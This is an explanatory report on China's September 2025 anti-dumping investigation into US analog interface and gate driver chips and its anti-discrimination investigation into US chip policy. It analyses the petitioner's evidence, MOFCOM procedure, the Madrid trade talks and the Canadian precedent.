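# China's September 2025 investigations into US analog chips and US chip policy

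## What did China announce on 13 September 2025, and what was happening at the time?

On Saturday 13 September 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opened two investigations into the American semiconductor sector. The first is an anti-dumping investigation into whether US companies have sold certain analog chips in China at unfairly low prices. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, such an investigation can lead to extra import duties. In the second, which MOFCOM calls an anti-discrimination investigation, the ministry is examining whether the US government's tariffs, export controls and other measures aimed at China's chip sector discriminate against China under its own Foreign Trade Law. US and Chinese officials were due to begin trade talks in Madrid the next day.

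### The two announcements

MOFCOM issued the anti-dumping case as Announcement No. 27 of 2025 and the anti-discrimination case as Announcement No. 50. *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (蒋, 熊 and colleagues, 2025), a client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the anti-dumping case as a traditional trade remedy and the anti-discrimination case as China's first use of the Foreign Trade Law powers behind it over chips.

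The anti-dumping case began with a petition that MOFCOM received on 23 July from the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial trade body acting for the domestic industry, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). The case covers analog commodity interface chips and gate driver chips made with processes of 40 nanometres and above. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025), a Bloomberg report, named Texas Instruments and Analog Devices as sellers of such products, and an Associated Press report in Newsday added ON Semiconductor. MOFCOM summarised the petitioner's evidence as showing that imports rose and their prices fell steeply between 2022 and 2024. MOFCOM expected to finish by 13 September 2026, with a possible six-month extension.

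Announcement No. 50 has a much wider reach. Its full text, in Huanqiu's *商务部:就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), lists four groups of US measures:

- tariffs since 2018 on Chinese goods, chips included, under Section 301 of US trade law;
- rules and letters since 2022 that restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and limit the part "US persons" may take in Chinese semiconductor projects;
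- restrictions on business and investment in China under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip production;
- guidance of May 2025 on the use of advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, and on the use of American AI chips to train Chinese models.

A closing clause also covers any other discriminatory US measure at any stage of the chip industry, from design to materials and tools. Such investigations usually last three months, but MOFCOM can extend them in special circumstances.

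A MOFCOM spokesperson commented on each case that day. On the second, the spokesperson accused Washington of containing China's development in advanced computing chips and artificial intelligence, and promised "corresponding measures" depending on circumstances. More surprisingly, the spokesperson also began the remarks on the anti-dumping case by condemning US export controls and the suppression of China's AI industry, and only then turned to interface chips and their prices. An anti-dumping investigation has to determine whether American companies sold chips too cheaply, and export controls have no bearing on that.

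### Analog chips, mature nodes and AI chips

Analog chips handle continuously varying quantities, such as voltage, sound or temperature, or manage electrical power, while digital chips compute with ones and zeros. Most electronic devices need both. In a car, for example, a digital processor can calculate that a motor should turn faster, but other components have to measure the motor's speed, carry the command and control the current.

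Of the two products in the anti-dumping case, interface chips do the second of those jobs, carrying data between parts of a system, such as a car's control units. Gate driver chips help with the third by switching power transistors on and off. The processor's own output is too weak to do this quickly, so the gate driver turns it into a short, strong pulse of current at the transistor's control terminal, its gate. One ordinary example, Texas Instruments' *UCC27525D*, has eight pins, delivers peaks of 5 amperes on each of two channels and works at temperatures from −40 to 140 °C. The distributor Mouser's product page for a related part, *Texas Instruments UCC27624V/UCC27624V-Q1 Dual-Channel Gate Drivers* (2025), lists uses in power supplies, motor drives and solar equipment.

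A "node" is a generation of chipmaking technology, labelled in nanometres. The number once described the size of features on the chip and is now closer to a brand name, but smaller still means newer and denser. Mature nodes are the older ones. Digital chips gain a great deal from shrinking because more transistors fit on the same area and each uses less power. Analog chips gain far less because very small transistors cannot withstand the higher voltages that many of these chips must handle, and slight differences between supposedly identical transistors matter more as they shrink, which reduces precision. An analog design can also stay on sale for a decade or longer, made on equipment that the manufacturer paid off years ago, so there is seldom a good reason to move it to a newer node.

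AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models, contain tens of billions of transistors, and manufacturers make the leading ones on processes of about 5 nanometres or below. Mature-node chips do simpler work in products such as home appliances and communications systems, as Malay Mail (2025) explained when MOFCOM first raised the subject.

US law treats the two classes differently. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the US has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and much of the equipment for making advanced chips, out of China. Texas Instruments classes its gate driver as EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to US export rules but not on the list of specifically controlled items. Such goods normally need no licence unless the buyer, destination or use is restricted. The anti-dumping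 case is therefore about chips that American companies can mostly sell freely in China, while much of the anti-discrimination case is about chips and machines whose sale there the US restricts.

### From December 2024 to the eve of Madrid

When MOFCOM acted in September 2025, the United States was already investigating China's chip industry. On 23 December 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation into China's alleged drive to dominate the semiconductor industry (USTR, 2024). It did so under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond to them, usually with tariffs. The investigation looked first at mature-node chips, which USTR calls "foundational" semiconductors, including those used in cars, medical devices, defence equipment and the power grid. It ended in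 December 2025 with a tariff that USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) set at zero until June 2027.

MOFCOM made its first public move on mature-node chips on 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its spokesperson said Chinese chipmakers had complained that US subsidies gave American companies an unfair advantage and let them export mature-node chips to China at low prices. Global Times quoted the spokesperson as saying that if the domestic industry filed an application, the authorities would assess it and open investigations as the law required. Several news reports, including Malay Mail's, took this conditional statement as an announcement that China would investigate. DW quoted the spokesperson as calling the industry's concerns "reasonable" and affirming its right to request an investigation. China's national semiconductor association said at the time that companies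 wanted to seek both anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations, but the July petition led only to the anti-dumping case.

President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, and Beijing retaliated. The two governments then met in Geneva in May, London in June and Stockholm in July, and agreed on successive 90-day pauses in the tariff war. The latest was due to expire on 10 November.

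Chips remained a source of dispute throughout. In July the US said it would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, sell its H20, a weaker AI chip, to China again. At the end of that month China's internet regulator said the H20 had serious security problems, and the authorities told Chinese companies to hold back from using it, according to CISTEC's *米中協議の概要* (2025), an overview by a Japanese export-control body. In late August the US announced it would withdraw the blanket permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. From 4 September, in its first anti-circumvention case, China extended anti-dumping duties on US optical fibre to a similar product that, in MOFCOM's view, American exporters had used to avoid the duties.

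On Friday 12 September, the US Commerce Department added 32 entries to its Entity List, 23 of them in China. The list names foreign organisations that the US government judges to be acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of doing so. Exporters need a licence to supply them. For nearly all the new Chinese entries, this requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, even gate drivers classified as EAR99, and officials presume they will refuse a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) explains that a committee drawn from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. According to Kharon, a compliance-data company, this was the first expansion since March and brought the list to more than 3,400 entries.

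The press reported 23 Chinese companies, though the entries include two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several are in the chip industry. The Commerce Department accused Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and its affiliates of obtaining American goods to support China's military modernisation, and accused the parent company of also supplying Russian military users. It accused two other companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, of acquiring American chipmaking equipment for subsidiaries of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Those subsidiaries were already on the list.

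MOFCOM protested on Saturday 13 September, the day it opened its own two investigations. It called the additions an abuse of export controls that stretched the idea of national security too far, in much the same words it used to announce the anti-dumping case. MLex's *China opposes new US export controls, questions timing before trade talks* (2025) reported that MOFCOM also questioned the timing of the additions, just before the talks in Spain. The Jiangsu association had filed its petition seven weeks before the protest.

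### The Madrid talks

The delegations met on 14 and 15 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the US side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang led the Chinese side. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said the agenda covered US tariffs, the "abuse" of export controls and TikTok, according to *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector* (Feng, 2025). The US Treasury also listed joint work against money laundering. *US, China kick off talks on trade, TikTok, in Madrid meeting* (Vaid, 2025) reported that Washington was also pressing Beijing to stop illicit shipments of technology goods to Russia.

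TikTok had the nearest deadline. A US law required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business or see the app shut down, and Trump's latest extension expired on 17 September. Arriving for the second day of talks, Bessent said a TikTok deal was very close but the Chinese side had made "aggressive asks", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says China Made ‘Aggressive Asks’ as TikTok Deal Lingers* (2025).

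That same Monday, another Chinese agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law. The case concerned Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox Technologies, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, which SAMR had approved in 2020 with conditions, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025). Nvidia could not force Chinese customers to buy its accelerators and Mellanox's networking gear together, and it had to keep supplying both to China on fair and non-discriminatory terms. SAMR had opened its investigation in December 2024. In its one-sentence September statement, it promised further investigation but did not say which condition Nvidia had breached or what penalty might follow. If the breach concerned the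 duty to supply, Nvidia was in an awkward position, because US export controls barred it from selling its best accelerators to China.

The talks ended that day with what both sides called a framework on TikTok. Bessent described it as a switch to US-controlled ownership on commercial terms that the private parties had already settled, and said that Trump and President Xi Jinping would speak that Friday to complete it. In the Chinese account, reported in *Scott Bessent says Trump and China have the framework of a TikTok* (Boak and Naishadham, 2025), Li more cautiously described a "basic framework consensus" on resolving the TikTok issue, reducing barriers to investment and promoting economic cooperation. Another Chinese official said the arrangement could involve licensing TikTok's algorithm, subject to Beijing's approval.

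Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the Chinese had come with a long list of demands in return for TikTok, including tariff cuts and the removal of US technology export controls (KSL, *TikTok ban threat won framework agreement with Chinese, Bessent says*). By his account, they got neither. The US instead agreed not to take certain future steps, which he would not specify but described as "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off". This is one negotiator's account, and neither government published the terms. CISTEC's overview supports it at least on export controls. It found no agreement at Madrid that changed US chip rules, and it notes that the US commerce secretary, whose department administers those rules, did not attend.

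Bessent and Greer appear to have said little or nothing in public about the two investigations that MOFCOM had opened on the eve of the talks. Greer's office did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions on the Saturday, and neither the interview nor Boak and Naishadham's report contains a remark on the investigations. Bessent did complain about the Nvidia announcement, saying that the two sides had discussed its poor timing, according to a Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives (2025). Investors paid more attention to the anti-dumping case, and shares in Texas Instruments fell by as much as 4.7%.

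On 16 September Trump postponed the TikTok deadline again, to 16 December, and on 19 September he spoke with Xi by phone. Later that month, S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) listed official discouragement of Nvidia's AI systems and the Mellanox finding among China's related moves. Both MOFCOM investigations went ahead. American exporters had until 3 October to register as interested parties in the anti-dumping case, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips*. In the anti-discrimination case, Washington had 30 days from the announcement to request government talks.

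## What does the anti-dumping case allege, and how strong is it?

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association alleges that American companies sell two kinds of analog chip in China for a fraction of their US prices, and that this has harmed Chinese producers. The association supplied nearly all the public evidence. MOFCOM reviewed the petition before opening the case, but only to decide whether it justified an investigation.

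### Which chips the case covers

The case covers interface and gate driver chips of US origin made at 40 nanometres or above. According to 陳 (2025), analysts at the research firm Bernstein said the main types include transceivers for CAN, the network that links a car's control units, and for RS485, a wiring standard common in factories, as well as isolated and multi-channel gate drivers. Catarata (2025), in *China's semiconductor strategy*, argued that the threshold matches what Chinese manufacturers can already make, which limits the disruption to Chinese industry.

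Importers declare these chips under customs code 8542.39.90, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The code is a catch-all for integrated circuits that are not processors, memories or amplifiers, so it covers many products outside the case. Customs totals alone therefore cannot show how many American gate drivers China bought, and the association's volume figures probably rely partly on estimates.

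A chip's origin can be hard to determine because one factory builds the circuits on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and another, often in a different country, cuts up the wafer and packages the chips. On 11 April 2025, at the height of the tariff war, the China Semiconductor Industry Association advised its members to declare the wafer factory's location as the origin, whether or not the chip was already packaged. *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) explains why. Under Chinese customs regulations, a product made in several countries originates where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", and the main sign of one is a change in the first four digits of its tariff code. Building circuits on a blank wafer changes those digits, but packaging the chips does not. 蒋 and colleagues therefore warned companies that packaging or relabelling a chip in a third country would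 not change its origin, and that customs could treat a false declaration as evasion.

The rule depends on where a chip's wafer is made, not on the company's nationality. The semiconductor news site 集微网 estimated that Texas Instruments makes about 90% of its wafers in its own plants, most of them in the United States, so the company is heavily exposed. Analog Devices gets only 30–40% of its wafer capacity from its own American plants and the rest from its factory in Ireland and contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan. An interface chip made at those non-American plants would fall outside the case. Infineon of Germany and NXP of the Netherlands have wafer plants in the United States, and a gate driver made there would count as American. Companies cannot easily avoid the case by moving production, because a new factory requires costly changes to the chip's manufacturing design, according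 to TrendForce's *China’s New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025).

### What the petitioner has to prove

MOFCOM's *Anti-dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2005) require proof of dumping, injury to the domestic industry and a causal link between them. Dumping means exporting a product at less than its normal value, which is usually the price of a comparable product in the exporter's home market. If there are no suitable home sales, MOFCOM can use the price in a third country, or the cost of production plus reasonable expenses and profit.

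The dumping margin is the gap between normal value and export price, as a percentage of the export price. Suppose a company charges $400 for a chip in the United States and $100 in China:

(400 − 100) ÷ 100 = 3, or 300%

A duty at that rate would add $300 to the Chinese price and close the gap. The rate looks larger than many readers would expect because it is calculated as a percentage of the Chinese price. The same gap is a 75% discount from the American price.

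The association alleges dumping margins of 302.41% for interface chips and 458.51% for gate drivers in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025), which collected figures from the Chinese press. If the association is right, American customers paid about four times as much as Chinese customers for interface chips and more than five and a half times as much for gate drivers.

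MOFCOM gave only two figures in its statement on the case and attributed both to the applicant's preliminary evidence. The other figures come from the applicant's side through press reports.

| Claim | Figure | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in imports, 2022–2024 | 37% | MOFCOM, citing the petitioner |
| Fall in import prices, 2022–2024 | 52% | MOFCOM, citing the petitioner |
| Units imported from the US | 1.159 billion in 2022, 1.59 billion in 2024 | TrendForce, from press reports |
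| Dumping margins, 2024 | 302.41% and 458.51% | TrendForce, from press reports |
| US share of Chinese imports | 47.81% in 2022, 62.14% in 2024 | TrendForce, from press reports |
| Average US share of the Chinese market, 2022–2024 | 41% | TrendForce, from press reports |

The regulations direct MOFCOM to assess injury by looking at the volume of dumped imports, their effect on domestic prices and the condition of the domestic industry. The association's price evidence includes figures for individual Texas Instruments parts. The price of one CAN interface chip, the TCAN1043DRQ1, fell from 2.10 yuan in early 2022 to 1.13 yuan in late 2024, and the prices of two of the company's gate drivers fell by 50% and 53%. Chinese producers' gross margins, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell by 38.76% on interface chips and 22.68% on gate drivers in 2024.

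The causal argument is that price cuts by American suppliers forced Chinese companies to lower their own prices, which shrank their profits. MOFCOM adopted this account when it opened the case, saying that the imports had depressed and suppressed domestic prices.

### What the 41% is a share of

Sources describe the 41% figure differently. TrendForce gives it as the average share of China's market held by the American products under investigation. Catarata says four companies (Texas Instruments, ON Semiconductor, Analog Devices and Broadcom) "collectively hold 41% of China's domestic market share". A reader could easily take his wording to mean 41% of all analog chips sold in China.

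*China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (Wei, 2025), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, reports figures from Soochow Securities, a Chinese broker. Soochow put Chinese demand at 3.5 billion chips in 2024, with domestic companies supplying a third and American companies accounting for 68% of imports. That works out at about 1.59 billion American chips, the same number as in the petition. It is also 45% of Chinese demand, which is consistent with a three-year average of 41% if the share was rising.

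The 41% is almost certainly a share of the narrow market for the two products in the case, counted in units. Wei calls the 3.5 billion chips China's demand for analog chips, but at the case's average price of 1.6 yuan each, they would be worth only 5.6 billion yuan. The same article values the whole Chinese analog market at more than 350 billion yuan.

### How well the evidence holds up

The price figures start in 2022, which favors the petitioner's case. Chips were scarce in 2021 and early 2022, and buyers paid high prices and ordered more than they needed. When the shortage ended, they used up their stocks, and much of the analog industry had too many chips to sell in 2023 and 2024. Part of the 52% fall from 2022 is therefore a return from shortage prices that would have happened without any dumping.

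The best reply to the glut explanation is that a worldwide glut should lower prices everywhere, so it can explain why a chip became cheaper in China but not why the same chip cost four times as much in the United States in the same year. The dumping calculation covers only 2024, so the high starting prices in 2022 affect the evidence of injury but not the dumping margin.

But there are also reasons to doubt the margins. Chip prices depend heavily on quantity, and an engineer who orders ten from a distributor may pay several times the unit price that a carmaker pays for a million. Comparing American catalogue prices with Chinese contract prices would produce an enormous margin even if the seller charged similar customers in both countries the same price. A real fourfold gap would also be hard to sustain, because chips are small and cheap to ship, so traders could buy them in China and resell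 them in America. Large buyers insist on authorised suppliers, which would limit that trade, but probably not enough to protect a gap of this size across an entire product group.

MOFCOM's regulations address the problem by requiring a fair comparison that accounts for differences affecting price. MOFCOM must end a case if the dumping margin is below 2%, so even if the association's 300% figure is ten times too high, the true margin of 30% would easily support duties. American suppliers have competed hard for Chinese customers, so some price difference between China and the United States is plausible, but not one as large as the association alleges.

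The volume figures support the petitioner's injury claim less than they first appear to. The American share of imports rose from 47.81% to 62.14%, which TrendForce presents as a loss for domestic producers. A share of imports can only show American suppliers gaining on other foreign ones. Dividing the American volumes by these shares gives total imports of about 2.42 billion units in 2022 and 2.56 billion in 2024. American sales rose by some 430 million units over that period, while other countries' sales fell by nearly 300 million. By this calculation, roughly two-thirds of the American gain was at the expense of other foreign suppliers.

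Chinese producers may not have lost market share. If American chips averaged 54.34% of imports and 41% of the market, then imports held about three-quarters of the market and Chinese companies about a quarter. Soochow estimates that the Chinese share was a third in 2024. These figures were calculated differently, so they are only weak evidence that the Chinese share was stable or growing.

That does not defeat the claim of injury, since a company can keep its customers and still lose money on them. Chinese regulations count depressed prices and weaker profits as well as lost sales. The fall in gross margins is the association's most persuasive evidence, and MOFCOM can check it using Chinese producers' accounts.

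The causal link is the weakest part of the case, because other factors were also reducing those profits. Wei reports that fierce competition had narrowed Chinese analog companies' margins and that most of them still sold mainly low-end and mid-range products. Many were selling similar chips to the same customers during a glut. The regulations forbid MOFCOM to attribute the effects of such factors to dumping, so it has to separate the harm caused by American prices from that caused by competition among Chinese companies.

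The petitioner's answer rests on Texas Instruments. Chinese trade media reported in 2023 that Texas Instruments was cutting prices widely in China, and TrendForce's *China's Probe into U.S. Chip Subsidies May Target Texas Instruments* (2025) reports that by January 2025 the company had already been accused of selling low-end and mid-range chips there at low prices. When the largest supplier cuts its prices, smaller rivals with similar products usually have to match it, so American pricing may have caused some of the competition among Chinese companies. WTO rules also do not require dumping to be the only cause of injury. But a price cut is not in itself dumping, and if Texas Instruments also charged less in the United States, it was just competing on price.

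Later events favour the American companies but may not affect the case. In October 2025 a Chinese broker's review, *AI 智驱产业浪潮，国产替代迈向纵深* (2025), described the analog industry as recovering and its global leaders as growing again. Analog prices reportedly rose in 2026. Rising prices weaken a claim that American suppliers were trying to drive out their rivals, and suggest that the earlier low prices owed much to the business cycle. But MOFCOM is examining dumping in 2024 and injury from 2022 to 2024, and a supplier that raised its prices in 2026 may still have dumped in 2024.

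Import volumes after the period seem more favorable to the petitioner's case. S&P Global found that Chinese imports of American analog chips rose by 324.9% in the year to July 2025 and reached a record, although they remained small overall. Some of the increase may have come from a change in how importers declared origin. Importers had often relied on product labels to establish origin before the April notice, according to a comment in TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025). If importers who had declared American chips as products of the country where they were packaged then switched to the wafer rule, recorded imports from the United States would have jumped without any more chips arriving.

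### From petition to duties

MOFCOM received the petition on 23 July and had 60 days to check the evidence and confirm that the petitioner represented the domestic industry. Producers supporting a petition must account for at least a quarter of domestic production and more than half the output of the producers that take a position on it. MOFCOM took 52 days, so it could legally have waited until after the Madrid talks.

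After registration closed, MOFCOM sent questionnaires on 22 October to foreign exporters and producers, Chinese producers and Chinese importers. Global Times' *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025) reported that they had 37 days to reply, which made the deadline 28 November. Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025) reported that MOFCOM wanted American companies to compare their costs and profits on the chips in the US and in China.

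Such questions are normal in an anti-dumping case, because investigators need the answers to calculate a dumping margin. The regulations allow the companies to request confidential treatment, but they would still be giving detailed commercial information to a government that wants Chinese chipmakers to replace them. If they refuse or answer incompletely, MOFCOM may rule on the "best information available", which could well be the petition, with its margins of 302% and 459%. A company with a much smaller price gap therefore has a strong reason to cooperate.

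The next formal step is a preliminary ruling on dumping, injury and causation. If MOFCOM finds all three, it can require importers to provide a deposit or other security, up to the preliminary dumping margin. It can also propose provisional duties, which the State Council's Tariff Commission must approve. Neither measure can begin within 60 days of a case opening, and each can last up to four months, or nine in special circumstances. After an adverse preliminary ruling, an exporter can offer to raise its prices, and MOFCOM may suspend or end the case in return.

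If MOFCOM extends the investigation from 12 months to the maximum of 18, it has until 13 March 2027. It used almost the full 18 months in its European brandy case, which it opened on 5 January 2024. It issued a preliminary ruling nearly eight months later and its final ruling on 4 July 2025, a day before the deadline (商务部, 2025).

Final duties can last up to five years, and MOFCOM can extend them if a review finds that dumping and injury would probably continue or return. The Tariff Commission sets a rate for each exporter, no higher than that exporter's dumping margin, and the Chinese importer pays the duty. The duties must also serve the public interest. Before final duties take effect, MOFCOM must close the case if the petitioner withdraws or the evidence proves insufficient, and it can also close the case if it considers continuing inappropriate.

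### Who stood to lose and gain

The direct losses looked manageable for the American companies. Bernstein estimated that the products in the case account for 11.4% of revenue at Texas Instruments, 10.2% at ON Semiconductor and 7.8% at Analog Devices, 陳 reported. China provides about 20% of total revenue at both Texas Instruments and ON Semiconductor. If its share of sales is the same for these products, about 2.3% of Texas Instruments' revenue was at risk (11.4% × 20%), and about 2% of ON Semiconductor's. Bernstein's own estimate of the effect was a low single-digit percentage at most.

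Bernstein was more concerned about the precedent of solar-grade polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels. A similar Chinese investigation led to duties of up to 57%, after which China's own solar industry expanded rapidly and came to dominate the field. Such duties can last for years. In November 2024, Chinese producers asked MOFCOM to extend those on American and South Korean polysilicon. But polysilicon is fairly uniform, so buyers can switch suppliers without redesigning their products. Analog chips come in thousands of designs, and carmakers and industrial customers test a new one at length before they trust it.

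According to Wei's figures, Chinese suppliers were still far behind Texas Instruments, which sells more than 100,000 products. Two of its Chinese competitors, SG Micro and Belling, sell 5,900 and about 4,560. Wei estimated that the American chips potentially subject to duties were worth about 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million) a year. That is a useful amount of business for Chinese companies of this size, but less than 1% of the Chinese analog market.

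SG Micro's shares rose 20% on the first trading day after the announcement and fell 4.7% on the next. The company told Yicai that the investigation had little effect on its performance. Bernstein also named Silergy, Novosense, 3PEAK and Joulwatt as possible beneficiaries, and expected Japanese and European suppliers such as Renesas and Infineon to gain indirectly.

Chinese buyers would bear at least part of the cost of any duties. On a chip at the average price of 1.6 yuan, a duty at the top polysilicon rate would add about 0.9 yuan, and a duty at the dumping margin the petitioner alleges for interface chips would add about 4.8 yuan. A carmaker could absorb either amount on a single chip more easily than it could replace a part it had already approved, so some carmakers would probably pay the duty and keep buying from Texas Instruments.

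## What is the anti-discrimination investigation, and what could it lead to?

The anti-discrimination investigation concerns the US government's chip policy, whereas the anti-dumping case concerns the prices American companies charge. If MOFCOM finds that the policy discriminates against China, the Chinese government can respond with tariffs or other trade restrictions, which need not be on chips. MOFCOM has completed one such investigation, against Canada, and it led to heavy duties on Canadian food.

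### The legal basis

MOFCOM relied on three articles of the Foreign Trade Law as it stood in 2025. Article 7 allows China to take "corresponding measures" against any country or region that adopts discriminatory trade prohibitions, restrictions or similar measures against it. Article 36 allows MOFCOM to investigate, alone or with other departments, anything it needs to examine in order to apply Article 7. Under Article 37, MOFCOM must announce an investigation publicly. It can then use questionnaires, hearings and site visits, or commission others to investigate, and must publish a report or ruling at the end.

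The law does not define discrimination. 蒋 and colleagues describe it as treating Chinese products, companies or industries differently without a reasonable justification. But Article 7 does not mention justification, and much of the dispute with Washington depends on whether a measure that singles out China for a good reason would still be discriminatory.

China's legislature revised the law on 27 December 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 March 2026. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Changhao Wei, 2025) compares the old and new texts side by side. Articles 7, 36 and 37 are now Articles 10, 41 and 42, and their wording has barely changed.

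The revision did widen China's powers elsewhere. The old Article 7 covered only countries and regions. Under the new Article 40, translated in National Law Review's *China’s National People’s Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* (2025), MOFCOM can also restrict trade with foreign companies and individuals. The grounds include seriously harming Chinese companies by breaking off normal business with them or discriminating against them. MOFCOM already had a similar power through its Unreliable Entity List, a blacklist created in 2019, but the law firm Covington's client alert *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026) explains that the revision gives that power a firmer legal basis. An American equipment maker that stopped serving a Chinese chip factory because of US export controls could now face trade restrictions under Article 40.

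The revision also added Article 51, which allows China to respond on its own when a treaty's dispute settlement system does not work, and Article 53, which allows MOFCOM to assess other countries' trade policies whenever it sees a need. The lawyer 赵 (2026) writes in *2025年《对外贸易法》修订要点与企业的因应措施* that the commerce minister said the revision was partly meant to provide a basis for countering foreign export controls and sanctions that violate international law.

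### How the procedure works

MOFCOM can open an anti-discrimination investigation on its own initiative, without a petition from Chinese industry. It needs only preliminary evidence that a foreign measure discriminates, and it does not have to compare prices or calculate a margin. Unlike the anti-dumping rules, Article 7 does not limit the size, duration or target of the response.

Announcement No. 50 set out the timetable for the US case. Interested parties could register on MOFCOM's online platform and had 20 days, until 3 October 2025, to request a hearing. Written comments were due within 30 days, by 13 October. The US government had the same deadline to request consultations. Anyone submitting confidential information had to provide a summary that other parties could read. The normal three-month investigation period would have ended on 13 December, but the law sets no deadline.

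### The Canadian precedent

In August 2024 Canada announced a 100% surtax on Chinese electric vehicles and a 25% surtax on Chinese steel and aluminium. MOFCOM opened its investigation on 26 September, five days before the first surtax took effect. Canada registered as a party but sent no comments and did not ask for consultations. In December MOFCOM sent questionnaires, which Chinese industry associations and 165 companies answered.

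In its ruling of 8 March 2025, MOFCOM found discrimination on three grounds:

- **Aim.** Canada had said openly that it wanted to build up its own manufacturing and protect investment from Chinese imports. It had consulted the public only about Chinese products, and in MOFCOM's view had decided against China in advance.
- **Procedure.** Canada had held public consultations but no formal investigation. It had not published the comments it received or given Chinese companies an adequate chance to defend themselves.
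- **Application.** The surtaxes applied only to Chinese goods, which therefore faced much higher tariffs than the same goods from other countries.

MOFCOM then looked at the damage. Canadian customs data showed that imports of the affected Chinese vehicles fell from about $70 million in September 2024 to $2 million in October and just $4,000 in November. Steel imports fell less sharply, and in December were 36% lower than a year earlier. These figures are good evidence that the surtaxes hurt Chinese exporters. The questionnaire, in which 97% of the companies said the surtaxes had harmed the competitiveness of Chinese industry, is less informative because companies facing a new tariff would be expected to say that.

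MOFCOM did not examine in its ruling whether Chinese subsidies or other policies might have justified Canada's response. It recorded complaints that Canada had distorted those policies, and treated the fact that Canada had singled out China as sufficient grounds for the ruling.

Zhong (2025), in *Nation takes steps targeting global trade protectionism*, reported that China's Tariff Commission announced the duties on the day of the ruling, to take effect on 20 March. China imposed them on farm and seafood products, including oil and meal from canola, a type of rapeseed that is one of Canada's main crops. None of the duties applied to vehicles, steel or aluminium.

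| Canadian goods | Extra duty from March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canola meal and peas | 100% | Suspended from March 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Lobster and crab | 25% | Suspended from March 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Frozen pork and some other seafood | 25% | Suspension due from January 2027 to the end of 2028 |
| Canola oil | 100% | No suspension announced |

The suspensions came from a preliminary arrangement on electric vehicles, metals and food, which Prime Minister Mark Carney reached when he visited Beijing in January 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada secures renewed market access with China to boost exports* (2026) lists the first suspensions, which initially ran only to the end of the year. Thomson Reuters' *China adjusts additional tariffs on certain Canadian imports and imposes anti-dumping duties* (2026) confirms that the duties on canola oil,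 pork and other seafood stayed in place.

In November 2026 Canada and China extended the arrangement. As part of the exchange, Canada prolonged its tariff relief for some Chinese steel and aluminium products (Global Affairs Canada, 2026, *Minister Sidhu announces extension of favourable market access for Canadian canola meal*). Two weeks later China agreed to suspend the duties on frozen pork and more seafood, and Canada exempted another 32 categories of metal products (Percival, 2026, *Canada and China Strike New Trade Deal Ahead of Trump Summit*). MOFCOM described China's side as an adjustment of "anti-discrimination measures" (闫, 2026, *China, Canada agree to 2-year extension of exemptions under preliminary arrangement*).

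This fits the ruling, in which MOFCOM said it could adjust, suspend or cancel the measures if Canada changed its policy, paid compensation or agreed a solution with China. China suspended the duties for fixed periods instead of abolishing them, so it could still let them return. How far the duties caused Canada to compromise is harder to judge. Exporters clearly wanted the Chinese market back, but Global Affairs Canada also presents the deal as part of a wider plan to diversify the country's trade.

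### Applying the three grounds to US chip policy

The US measures differ in how far they single out China, which matters most for the third ground, application.

| US measures under investigation | What they do | Whom they affect |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301 tariffs since 2018 | Add duties to Chinese goods, including chips | China only |
| Export controls since 2022 | Restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and work by "US persons" on Chinese chip projects | Mainly China, but some rules cover dozens of other countries |
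| CHIPS Act conditions since 2022 | Limit how far subsidised companies can expand chipmaking in China | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Guidance of May 2025 | Warns against using advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and against letting US AI chips train Chinese models | Chinese chips and AI developers, including outside China |

MOFCOM would have little difficulty establishing the aim of the US measures. American officials have said for years that they want to keep advanced chip technology from China, and the title of USTR's 2025 tariff notice accuses China of targeting the semiconductor industry "for dominance". The US can answer that its export controls are meant to hold back China's military, whereas Canada wanted to protect its manufacturers. The difference is real, but it would matter only if MOFCOM were willing to consider why the US imposed the controls.

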